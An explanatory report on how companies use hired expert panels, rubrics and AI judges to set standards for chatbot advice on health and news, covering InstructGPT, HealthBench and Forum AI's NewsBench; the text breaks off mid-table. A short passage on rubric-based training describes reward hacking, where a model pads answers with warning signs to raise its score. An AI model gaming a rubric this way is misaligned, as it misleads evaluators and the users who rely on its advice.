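# Hired expert panels as the standard for AI advice on health, finance and news

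## How expert judgments become a model's behaviour

A program can check a sum or test a piece of code, but it cannot check advice about chest pain, a pension or an election in the same way. Companies that build AI chatbots therefore pay doctors, investors, journalists and former officials to say what a good answer is, and then test or train their models against those judgments. The experts a company hires form its *expert panel*, which it draws from a wider *expert pool*, such as all the licensed doctors in a country. The panel's recorded verdicts serve as a *reference standard*, the set of judgments that developers treat as correct.

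One chatbot may advise millions of people, so it matters whose judgments enter the standard and how much a different panel would have changed it. It also matters whether the people who set the standard have *legitimacy*, the right to set it for others, which is distinct from skill in setting it. Both questions depend on how a doctor's opinion gets into a model's behaviour, a process in which people other than the doctor make many of the choices.

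A user might tell a model that they have had mild chest pain since dinner and ask whether to go to hospital tonight. The answer depends partly on how often pain like this comes from the heart, which is a factual question. It also depends on a *value judgment*, a judgment about what matters or how much risk is acceptable. Somebody has to decide how small a chance of a heart attack justifies a night in an emergency department, and two doctors who agree on the odds may still disagree about that.

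### Choosing the people and the task

The company first decides which experts to recruit. Emergency physicians, cardiologists and family doctors see chest pain in different settings, so their advice may differ. The company then decides what to ask them. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* describes the older form of the practice, in which fraud analysts mark each transaction in a set as fraudulent or legitimate and developers compare a model's output with those marks. The chest pain question does not fit that form because many differently worded answers could be acceptable.

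Developers commonly ask panel members to write an ideal answer, rank several sample answers, or write a *rubric*, a list of criteria, often with points, for grading any answer. An ideal answer preserves a doctor's wording, and a ranking shows which answer the doctor preferred, but neither records the doctor's reasons. A rubric does record reasons, but only those that can be written as checklist items.

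*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the first two methods for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. Hired labellers wrote example answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Labellers then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The developers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a labeller would prefer. Its output was the *reward*, the score that a model is trained to raise.

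The researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that the model therefore reflected their own preferences as well as the labellers'. They asked labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A similar change in instructions could lead a doctor to reject an answer about chest pain that they would otherwise have preferred.

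### Rubrics and the AI judge

Rubrics make the choices easier to see. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a simple formula for turning one into a score:

reward = (total weight of the criteria the answer meets) ÷ (total weight of all the criteria)

They sorted criteria into four classes and set the weights by hand: 1.0 for "essential", 0.9 for "pitfall" (an error the answer should avoid), 0.7 for "important" and 0.3 for "optional". The invented rubric below applies those weights to the chest pain question. Answer 1 is to go to hospital tonight. Answer 2 is to call the family doctor in the morning unless warning signs appear.

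| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises going to hospital tonight | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Avoids false reassurance | 0.9 | met | met |
| Lists warning signs that call for an ambulance | 0.7 | met | met |
| Mentions causes other than the heart | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Reward | | 2.6 ÷ 2.9 = 0.90 | 1.9 ÷ 2.9 = 0.66 |

If another panel had worried more about needless emergency visits and made the morning call the essential item, Answer 1 would fall to 0.55 and Answer 2 would rise to 1.00, even though the user and the medicine were the same.

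Developers often choose the weights themselves. *MedUPS* (2026), a project on diagnosing uncommon cases, gives correctness three times the weight of completeness. It reports that its developers chose the weights in advance and do not know how much the trained model depends on them. Sometimes no expert writes the criteria either. In *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a language model is told to act as lead physician on a hospital review board and write the rubrics. Its scale runs from −10 to 10, with −8 or worse for potentially life-threatening errors, such as a missed warning sign, and +1 to +3 for good standard practice. A model therefore loses more for missing one heart attack than it gains from several competent pieces of reassurance. Many doctors would probably approve of that weighting, but it is a choice about risk made in a prompt.

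Developers then mostly use an *AI judge*, a language model set up to grade answers as the panel would, to apply the rubric to thousands of answers. They compare its grades with people's grades for the same answers, and can adjust its instructions or swap the underlying model if the match is poor. Huyen cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Huyen also lists known faults of AI judges, including that the same judge can give the same answer different scores on two occasions. In one study, two judges preferred answers of about 100 words with factual errors to correct answers of about 50 words.

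*Health-SCORE* (2026), a project that trains health models on rubric scores, stresses that the judge in its tests only checks criteria that physicians wrote and does not define them. This is a real safeguard, but the judge still has to interpret the criteria. *CoCA* (2026), a paper on rubric-based training, instructs its judge to pass an answer only if it satisfies every part of a criterion, but not to require every example when the criterion contains "such as" or "for example". So a doctor who wrote "lists warning signs such as sweating, breathlessness and arm pain" set an easier test, perhaps unintentionally, than one who left out "such as".

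### How a test becomes a training target

Developers can use the same rubric and judge to test a model without changing it, or to train it. For training, Gunjal and colleagues had a small model write 16 answers to each prompt, had an AI judge score them, and then adjusted the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the rubric gives higher scores to "go tonight", repeating this over thousands of prompts would make the model more likely to give that advice, even in reply to questions no panel member ever saw.

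Rubrics written to test models can easily be used to train them. HealthBench is a test of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the conversations for testing and drew 3,500 training prompts from the rest. A model trained with the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8% on the test conversations. Training with rubrics written by a language model led to a score of 35.9% when the language model was given reference answers and 32.0% when it was not. A model trained on an AI judge's ratings from 1 to 10, with no rubric, scored 23.9%.

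Those figures suggest that developers can do a lot with a modest amount of expert material, since a language model can turn reference answers into rubrics about as useful as the physicians' own. They are weaker evidence that the advice improved. Testing on conversations held out of training stops a model from simply memorising the test, but the test rubrics and the human training rubrics came from the same project. A higher score therefore means closer agreement with that project's physicians, and a different group of doctors might not see the same gain. *Health-SCORE* tests its models on physicians' rubrics for a related reason, since testing them on the rubrics that supplied the reward would be circular.

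A model can also learn to score higher without giving better advice, a failure known as reward hacking. If every mention of a warning sign earns credit, a long list of warning signs raises the score, whether or not a frightened reader can use it. A good score on a test is therefore weaker evidence of good advice once the test has become a training target. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines reward hacking in rubric-based training, with experiments on medical benchmarks.

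### Measuring agreement

All of this is simplest if the panel members agree. *Inter-rater agreement* is how often two raters give the same verdict on the same item. The raw figure can flatter, because two people who say yes to nearly everything will agree most of the time by accident. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two doctors each read 100 answers about chest pain and mark whether the advice is safe. Both say yes to 85 and both say no to 5. They disagree on the other 10, and each doctor says yes to 5 of those. They therefore agree on 90 of the 100 answers. But each doctor said yes 90% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about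 0.44.

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If chance agreement between two answers is taken as 50%, their kappa is about 0.45, practically the same as the doctors', although their raw agreement looks much worse. A low kappa does not show why raters differ. The criterion may be vague, one rater may be careless, or both may hold defensible but different views about when a person should go to hospital.

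The cheapest way for developers to handle disagreement among raters is to have only one person rate each item, so that it never shows up. Most InstructGPT comparisons were each rated by just one contractor to save money. When several people rate the same item and disagree, developers may take a vote, ask the raters to discuss it, or discard the item.

The rule for combining raters' answers can produce a "consensus" that most raters did not choose. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, gives an example from a set of 58,000 Reddit comments tagged for emotion. Five people tagged the line "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and gave five different responses. The final dataset kept any label that at least two people had chosen, so the line was labelled "approval", which three of the five had not picked. Kucharski argues that a model trained on such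 data learns, at best, the rule that combined the raters' answers. A developer could instead openly copy one named expert, or train the model to predict the whole spread of opinion.

### What a vote does to a 60% opinion

Suppose 60% of doctors would send a patient with chest pain to hospital tonight and 40% would have them wait until morning. If patients see doctors at random, about 60% will hear that they should go tonight. The advice patients receive then roughly reflects the split among doctors, and a patient who doubts the first opinion has a fair chance of getting a different one from a second doctor.

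If 60% of doctors favour answer A, a majority vote of nine doctors drawn at random will choose A about 73% of the time. With 25 doctors this rises to about 85%, and with 101 to about 98%. These figures assume that the doctors judge independently; errors they share would not cancel out. A model trained on the winning answer gives it to nearly everyone, so when A wins, a view held by 60% of doctors appears in nearly all of the chatbot's answers.

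A small panel may also pick the minority's answer. Nine doctors drawn this way will choose B about 27% of the time, and the model will then give that advice to nearly everyone. Two companies that each drew their own nine would get opposite answers about 39% of the time, and both could truthfully say that practising doctors had set the standard.

Training can nearly erase a minority view among experts, even without a vote. In the method of Ouyang and colleagues, the difference between two answers' rewards represents the log odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. If 60% of doctors prefer A to B, the fitted difference is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41, so the reward model still reflects the minority view. The next stage maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. Engineers set the strength of this penalty, β, which determines how much of the doctors'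 disagreement survives. If there are only two possible answers and the earlier model gave them equally often, the optimum is to give A and B in the ratio (0.6 ÷ 0.4)^(1/β). With β at 1, the model gives A 60% of the time, matching the doctors. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 58 to 1, and the model gives A about 98% of the time.

Whether that is a loss depends on what the doctors disagree about. If the dispute is factual and the majority is right, users gain from hearing A every time, and a large panel is better than one doctor picked at random. If the 40% put more weight on avoiding a needless night in hospital, the panel has decided how much risk users should accept without their input. A rubric could instead give credit for explaining that doctors disagree and why, but someone has to decide to include that item.

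### From general labellers to paid specialists

InstructGPT's labellers were not specialists. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data company. It first tested how sensitive they were to harmful content and how closely their labels agreed with the researchers'. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "not claiming" that these labellers, the researchers or OpenAI's customers were the right source of preferences.

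Companies have since moved towards people with credentials. In September 2025 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, laid off at least 500 workers from its data annotation team ahead of a planned tenfold increase in specialist tutors, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). xAI may not have completed that expansion, since Miller's *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (2026) reported that it paused the recruitment the following June. The wider market has grown large. Mercor, a startup that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

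A specialist is more likely than a generalist to know which chest pains are dangerous, but asking many specialists is expensive. Built In, a technology jobs site, lists generalist roles at one data firm at $20 to $40 an hour. At the lower rate, nine generalists cost $180 for an hour of grading the same answers, while nine lawyers at $400 an hour cost $3,600. OpenAI had already relied on one opinion for most comparisons because of cost, even when opinions were cheap.

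## News and politics: Forum AI's panel of prominent experts

Forum AI, a startup that grades chatbots on news and politics, uses AI to reduce the cost of expert labour. It asks senior figures to explain at length what makes an answer good, turns their explanations into written rules, and has AI judges apply the rules to thousands of answers. Campbell Brown, a former television anchor who later ran news partnerships at Meta, founded the company in 2025 with Robbie Goldfarb, who had worked on AI trust and safety, also at Meta. In May 2026 the company published NewsBench, a test of four leading chatbots, and reported that they failed on 90% of questions about elections.

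Politics is a harder subject for a panel than chest pain. Doctors can find out that they were wrong about chest pain because hospitals eventually learn which patients had heart attacks. No later event shows whether an answer about voter ID laws was neutral, so the panel can be checked only against people's judgments. That makes it more important who its members are.

### Members and terms

Forum AI launched with a network of more than 500 experts, according to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI*. The best known were Democratic former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers, Republican former House Speaker Kevin McCarthy, historian Niall Ferguson and CNN anchor Fareed Zakaria. TheWrap's *Ex-Meta Executive, CNN Anchor Campbell Brown Launches Forum AI* also listed conservative commentator Scott Jennings and the politicians Iván Duque Márquez of Colombia and Vuk Jeremić of Serbia.

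The names the company puts forward have since changed. HumanX's *Campbell Brown*, a speaker biography for a technology conference in April 2026, adds Antony Blinken, Secretary of State under President Biden, and Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, to McCarthy, Ferguson and Zakaria. The version for the March 2027 conference names only Blinken, McCarthy and two institutions. Summers appears in neither. These are short publicity lists, so a missing name does not prove that someone has left.

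Forum AI pays some of its experts, and others hold equity in it. Axios reports that others take part because they think being cited by popular models would help their brand. An expert with equity gains if AI companies buy Forum AI's services, and one who hopes for citations gains if models favour sources like them. The partner institutions may have a similar interest. They include Cleveland Clinic, Mount Sinai Health System and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, as well as think tanks such as the Atlantic Council, the Carnegie Endowment, the Hudson Institute and the Manhattan Institute. Think tanks are one of the six kinds of source that NewsBench grades. None of this shows that anyone has changed a verdict to suit their interests.

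Perplexity's venture fund invested in Forum AI's $3 million seed round. Perplexity's AI search engine competes with the four chatbots in NewsBench but was not included in the test. Forum AI charges AI companies a monthly fee for evaluations and offers them training data, so the companies it grades in public are potential customers. Its experts' judgments could also be used to train chatbots as well as to test them.

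### From interviews to AI judges

*NewsBench*, the white paper on the test (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), divides the experts into two tiers. In Tier 1, senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders define the standards and settle hard cases. In Tier 2, subject specialists grade answers. The paper describes them by role, for example as investigative journalists who have covered one beat for decades.

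Interviewers show the senior experts real chatbot answers and ask which details drove their verdicts and what would have changed them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has held several hundred hours of interviews across all its subjects. A small in-house group then turns the transcripts into draft rules. As with InstructGPT, the people who write the instructions influence the result, because they decide which of an expert's reasons become rules.

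Forum AI grades neutrality with a flowchart that it keeps mostly secret. A grader first decides what kind of prompt the user wrote. If the user asked for an argument for one side, a faithful one-sided argument passes and a refusal fails. If the prompt contains a false or loaded premise, the answer must correct it without overcorrecting. If the user asked what the government should do, the answer must set out the positions without steering the user toward one. The flowchart ends in a pass or a fail, and a separate set of rules classifies each failure as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither.

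Specialists then try the draft rules on real answers, and the team rewrites the rules where the specialists disagree. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes this back-and-forth as continuing until the experts recognise the results as what they would have concluded themselves.

Once the rules are settled, two specialists independently label each item in a reference set. If they disagree, a senior expert decides. When the dispute reflects a deep difference of opinion, a larger group considers it, and votes if it cannot agree. So "expert consensus" in NewsBench usually means that two specialists agreed or one senior expert decided, without input from the rest of the 500-person network.

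Finally, engineers adjust the AI judges until their grades match the labels. The judges' instructions include the experts' criteria, reasoning and sample verdicts. Forum AI also reuses this material on neighbouring topics. Its *Expert-in-the-Loop* reports that judgments about bias carry over well within a broad area such as global conflicts, so the company can collect them from fewer experts. A few experts' views of what counts as bias can therefore affect how the AI judges grade stories that those experts never read.

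### How well the experts and the judges agree

Forum AI measures agreement between experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa, but also works with more than two raters. The company aims for at least 0.67. The table shows the results on items that its engineers had not used to adjust the judges.

| Judgment | Items | Agreement between experts (alpha) | AI judge matches the final expert label |
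|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 146 | 0.83 | 79% |
| Source is state-controlled | 147 | 0.69 | 97% |
| Factual claim is supported | about 300 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Answer is neutral | 159 | 0.72 | 86% |
| Direction of political lean | 99 | 0.65 | 78% |

Forum AI wrote in *Introducing NewsBench*, the post that launched the test, that its judges had reached 86% agreement with the expert consensus. That figure matches only the agreement rate of the neutrality judge, which gave the experts' verdict on about 137 of 159 answers. It is not an average over the whole test, and the judge of factual claims did noticeably worse.

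The experts often disagreed about facts. Wilde and colleagues give the example of a claim that "most states" openly say that the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two fact-checkers could find the same evidence and still differ on whether it supports "most". Under the rules, they were to mark a claim false only when evidence clearly contradicted it, and to mark ambiguous claims true.

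The AI judge was stricter than the experts. It matched 74% of the labels in its test. A judge that called every claim true would have matched about 80%, because only about a fifth of the claims were unsupported, but it would have caught no errors. The AI judge caught about three-quarters of the unsupported claims, though the averages in the paper imply that experts had accepted roughly half of the claims it called false. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 such disputed cases and found that 60% were correct flags or involved real ambiguity. On that basis, Wilde and colleagues describe about 85% of all the judge's verdicts of "false" as correct or defensible. Since the experts' rule was to let ambiguous claims pass, the published error rates probably include some claims that a human fact-checker would have accepted.

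Experts' agreement on types of source rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after Forum AI rewrote the rules, which shows that the rules became clearer but not that they became better. For example, experts would agree almost perfectly when applying a rule that failed every answer containing the word "regime", but that rule would be a poor measure of neutrality.

Goldfarb and colleagues also tested whether an AI system could do without the experts. They asked two AI coding agents to write their own rubrics for source quality without seeing the experts' labels. In identifying bad sources, the expert-guided judge agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.79, while the agents' rubrics reached 0.30 and 0.03. The researchers conclude that a capable model cannot replace expert guidance. The low scores could equally reflect the agents having to guess the experts' definition of a bad source, which covered commercial,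 informal and state-controlled sources. The experiment shows that the panel's standard contains choices a model will not reproduce unaided, but not that those choices are right. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether another, equally qualified panel would have produced materially different labels.

### What NewsBench found

Forum AI put 3,136 prompts (3,135 according to the white paper) to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and collected 12,542 responses. AI judges graded the responses, although the launch post calls them "expert-judged". The experts had labelled about 2,500 items to build and check those judges. Just under half of the prompts came from real users on Reddit and similar sites. Experts wrote another 24%, many of them to probe known weak spots, and the rest were synthetic. Because this mixture was deliberately difficult, the failure rates are probably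 higher than they would be in average conversations.

These are the results for the models as they stood on 10 May 2026, with web search switched on:

| | ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a false claim | 8.9% | 24.6% | 41.1% | 42.9% |
| Claims per answer | 13.9 | 11.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Share of claims that were false | 0.85% | 3.07% | 4.30% | 3.62% |
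| Answers that failed on neutrality | 25.2% | 17.0% | 17.8% | 29.9% |
| Direction of partisan failures | 15.5 to 1 left | 4.9 to 1 left | 12.7 to 1 left | 4.2 to 1 right |
| Source quality, out of 100 | 74.3 | 78.8 | 81.5 | 73.7 |

Across the four models, about 30% of answers contained at least one false claim. Longer answers do worse on this measure because they contain more claims. A smaller share of Grok's claims than Claude's were false, but Grok made more claims per answer, so slightly more of its answers contained an error. Gemini's claims were only a little more reliable than Grok's, but its answers were shorter, so far fewer of them contained an error. Chatbots score better on tests built on single questions. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, Stanford HAI's audit of six commercial chatbots, reports average accuracy between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of six regional news services,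 and 79.3% for Hindi.

ChatGPT's lead on facts is large, but the judge that checked the claims ran partly on GPT-5.5, the model it was grading. A model that makes a false claim in an answer may also miss that error when grading. The judge could search the web, which should limit the problem. The neutrality judge ran on an earlier version of Claude and scored Gemini slightly higher than Claude.

Error rates were also higher on prompts about breaking news (44%) than on those about settled topics (26%), according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*.

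About 15% of all answers cited at least one foreign outlet that Forum AI classes as state-controlled. On foreign policy questions, the share was 35%, with ChatGPT at 51% and Grok at 44%. Commercial sources appeared in over 45% of answers. Claude and Grok both cited Ammo.com, an online ammunition seller, when asked about liberals' views of gun regulation.

### What the 90% figure counts

An election answer counted towards the 90% if it contained a factual error, leaned clearly to one side or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. About 36% of the answers contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's report, which The Star carried as *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). At least 54% of the answers must therefore have failed only because they leaned to one side or cited such an outlet.

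That share is surprisingly high. Across all topics, about 22% of answers failed on neutrality and 15% cited a state-controlled outlet. Adding those rates to the 36% gives at most 73%, and only if no answer failed in more than one way. Either the election answers did much worse than average on neutrality or sources, or the headline figure used a broader sourcing test than the launch post suggests. Bloomberg's wording, "accuracy, bias, or source selection", is consistent with a broader test.

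Readers can easily take the figure to mean that chatbots get nine facts in ten wrong. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter post about the results, had "The tools are wrong 90% of the time" in its headline. Its author disclosed in the post that she was one of Forum AI's experts.

Any panel would count some of these answers as failures, because they contain errors that anyone with the documents can confirm. Gemini reported that health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65% to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%. Claude attributed two quotations to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier.

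Other verdicts look factual but depend on how the panel defined its categories. The white paper lists Qatar-funded Al Jazeera, Russia's RT and China's Xinhua as examples of state-controlled outlets. It exempts the BBC, NPR and Deutsche Welle as state-funded but editorially independent. Another panel might have classified Al Jazeera with the BBC. If chatbots often cite Al Jazeera on the Middle East, reclassifying it would noticeably lower the 35% figure for foreign policy.

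Verdicts on neutrality depend more than any others on who sits on the panel, though the degree varies. Forum AI gave each chatbot two opposite statements, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it received. A panel of any political leaning could object to that, since its two answers contradicted each other. Grok took the conservative side both times. A panel would call that a failure only if it considered the question open. Many people on either side of the dispute consider it settled and would mark the answer differently.

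### How the midpoint changes the result

A panel that judges slant needs some idea of what counts as neutral. NewsBench has no explicit scale, but its rules implicitly set a midpoint by determining which premises are loaded and which disputes are settled. Small changes in that midpoint can greatly change the results.

Suppose that the slant of a chatbot's answers follows a normal distribution with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, where negative numbers are further left. An answer fails if it lies more than 2 from the midpoint. With the midpoint at 0, an answer fails on the left if its slant is below −2, which is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. That happens 6.7% of the time. It fails on the right if its slant is above 2, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and happens 0.6% of the time. Left failures outnumber right ones by about 11 to 1. Other panels, grading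 exactly the same answers, would report something else:

| Panel's midpoint | Left failures | Right failures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.6% | 0.3% | 35 to 1 |
| 0 | 6.7% | 0.6% | 11 to 1 |
| −0.25 | 4.0% | 1.2% | 3 to 1 |
| −0.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1 to 1 |

Two reasonable panels could easily place the midpoint a quarter of a standard deviation apart, which is enough to change the ratio of left to right failures from 11 to 1 to 3 to 1. The total failure rate would change much less, from 7.3% to 5.2%. A stricter panel would find many more biased answers but a milder imbalance. If it kept the midpoint at 0 but failed any answer more than 1 away from it, 31% of answers would fail on the left and 6.7% on the right, a ratio of less than 5 to 1.

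NewsBench's real ratios are also sensitive to labelling errors by the judge. ChatGPT failed on neutrality in about 790 answers. With 15.5 left-leaning failures for every right-leaning one, no more than about 48 of those answers leaned right. If the judge had wrongly labelled another 48 right-leaning answers as left-leaning, the true ratio would be about 7 to 1. Errors on that scale are plausible, since the judge matched the experts' label for political lean 78% of the time, and the experts' own agreement on lean fell just short of Forum AI's target.

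The order of the models is more reliable than the ratios, such as the claim that ChatGPT is 15 times more likely to fail on the left. Moving the midpoint shifts every model's ratio in the same direction, so if the models' answers are about equally spread out, Grok would remain to the right of the other three wherever a panel placed the midpoint.

### The argument for a small, prominent panel

Forum AI argues that the choice of experts matters more than the choice of metrics, and that a few distinguished people are better than many ordinary raters. It makes this case most fully in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*. In its view, AI companies should not grade their own work, because they would also decide which failures count and which results to publish. It says crowds of raters can tell whether an answer is coherent, but most raters lack the background to judge whether an account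 of Iranian nuclear negotiations treats the competing arguments fairly. It also argues that well-known experts have reputations to lose, so they are harder to pressure or buy. In *When AI Needs Judgment, Not Just Data*, one of the company's leaders contrasts a graduate student who labels political content for cash with a journalist who has covered conflicts across continents.

Forum AI asks that its experts be able to state opposing views fairly, but does not claim that they are free of opinions. It warns that seeking equal numbers from the left and right can distract from finding independent thinkers. It concedes that in contested cases its judges may give only one of several defensible verdicts, and it passes the hardest cases to its bipartisan panel and its own leadership.

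The point about self-grading is a good one, and Forum AI is more independent of the labs than their own staff are. But its customers and investors make it less independent than an auditor with no commercial interest in AI. The argument from reputation is weaker, because it applies best to people whose names are attached to particular verdicts, and the white paper identifies the specialists who labelled the answers only by their jobs. Concern for reputation can also bias a verdict. A former party leader's standing depends partly on their own side, which may object if they rule that an answer favourable to the other side was fair.

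Bipartisan membership protects against some biases more than others. Summers and McCarthy would probably disagree about taxes, but former cabinet members, congressional leaders and television anchors have all done well within the same institutions and may share assumptions about American alliances or which news outlets deserve trust. If those assumptions are wrong, they would be a *shared bias*, an error that panel members have in common and that averaging does not remove. NewsBench currently classifies political lean only as left or right in American terms. Wilde and colleagues plan to add other dimensions, such as globalist versus anti-globalist, on which a panel like this one might be less balanced.

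Some of the evidence for the claim about skill is awkward for Forum AI. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) followed forecasts by 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics. The experts the media sought out most tended to forecast less accurately than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock attributed this to journalists' preference for confident people with one big idea, who are wrong more often than cautious people who draw on many. If experts become famous more for confidence than for accuracy, fame is a poor guide to whom a company should hire.

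Tetlock's finding about fame undermines the inference from prominence to good judgment, so Forum AI would need separate evidence that its experts judge well. The finding does not settle whether they do, because they are not making forecasts, and someone who predicts elections badly might still judge carefully whether an article treats both sides fairly. Some of the panel's members also owe their fame to high office rather than punditry. The finding gives no reason to prefer untrained raters, since it comes from comparing experts with other experts.

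Forum AI screens its experts. Candidates work through practice cases before they join, which Goldfarb and colleagues say test how carefully people reason, not whether they reach the company's answers. They also cite Tetlock's later research, in which "superforecasters" who used structured methods and regular feedback did much better than experts who worked without that structure. But superforecasters could improve because events showed them when they were wrong. Goldfarb and colleagues also cite Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's 2009 conclusion that expert intuition is reliable where the world is regular enough to learn from and gives feedback. Checking whether a quotation is real meets those conditions, but judging neutrality mostly does not, because an editor who misjudges it hears complaints from readers who have slants of their own. Even if the panel proved skilled, that would not settle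 whether it had any authority to set the standard for everyone else.

### Neutrality standards from a company and a government

Researchers can set a midpoint without a prominent panel by using ordinary readers' ratings of political slant. AI companies and governments have also written their own standards.

OpenAI published an in-house measure in October 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each, from liberal and emotionally charged through neutral to conservative and charged. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded the answers from 0 to 1 on five faults:

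- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing to engage without good reason

OpenAI based the rubric on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and wrote model answers to illustrate the standard. Even those answers did not score a perfect zero. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models, whose worst score was 0.138. In a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed any sign of political bias.

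Seven months later, Forum AI judged that about 25% of answers from a newer ChatGPT model failed on neutrality. The tests differed in almost every way, so the two results do not contradict each other. OpenAI left out answers that used web search, and its 0.01% figure comes from traffic in which most questions have nothing to do with politics. Still, a company can look nearly unbiased or heavily slanted depending on which published standard is used.

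OpenAI's paired questions have an advantage over a panel's overall verdict because comparing a model's answers to liberal and conservative versions of a question can reveal inconsistency without anyone first agreeing on a midpoint. In OpenAI's test, strongly charged liberal prompts pulled the models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones did. But comparing answers would miss the slant of a model that answered all five versions the same way. To catch that, the grader has to know which viewpoints an answer should include, and OpenAI decided that in this test.

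In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, set a standard for the AI that the US government buys. It issued memorandum M-26-04 to carry out an executive order on "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who advises Forum AI and co-wrote both of its papers, summarises the memorandum in *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*. The memorandum requires "truth-seeking", which means giving priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "ideological neutrality", which means that models should be nonpartisan tools and not encode ideological judgments. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

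An elected government has a stronger claim than a startup to set rules for public purchases, but it also has a stake in how chatbots describe it. Hall argues that officials can set ground rules but should not rule on individual answers. Yet principles this broad have little effect until someone applies them to a specific answer, such as one about voter ID laws or Iran. Hall described agencies as scrambling to evaluate models without an established method, and Forum AI offers to help government contractors meet such requirements. A panel that includes former officials could therefore decide what the government's own standard means in practice.

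## Health questions: the physicians behind HealthBench

A medical panel, unlike a panel on politics, can check its advice against what later happened to patients. OpenAI did not do this for HealthBench, its 2025 test of 5,000 health conversations, so the reference standard consists entirely of physicians' opinions. Most of the conversations are synthetic and have no patients to follow up. OpenAI also released tens of thousands of the physicians' individual verdicts, which outside researchers have used to study where the physicians disagreed.

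### From 262 physicians to one score

*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, reports that HealthBench's panel had 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties. The physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese test, reports 48,562 criteria in HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation.

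Each criterion carries up to 10 points, positive for something a good answer contains and negative for an error or a danger. The AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The score works like the rubric reward described earlier, except that negative points lower an answer's total but do not count towards the maximum. Suppose the positive criteria for a chest pain question add up to 20 points. An answer that earns 14 of them but also meets a −8 criterion for false reassurance scores 6 ÷ 20, or 30%.

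HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, which cover critical behaviour such as telling a user to seek emergency care. Several physicians validated these criteria. To check the AI judge, OpenAI had physicians grade models' answers against the same criteria. These are the grades that outsiders have studied.

### Where the physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 of the 262 physicians. In each judgment, a physician recorded only whether one answer in one conversation met one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas call each combination of conversation, answer and criterion a case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

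Much of that agreement could be chance, because the physicians said yes 77% of the time, and two people saying yes at random that often would agree on about 65% of cases. Cohen's kappa is a little under 0.4, slightly lower than for the two imaginary doctors who graded chest pain advice earlier.

Borgohain and Mariathas then asked what made the verdicts vary. They fitted a statistical model that divides the variance of the yes-or-no verdicts into three parts:

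| Source | Share of variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians say yes more often than others, whatever the case |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are easier to meet than others |
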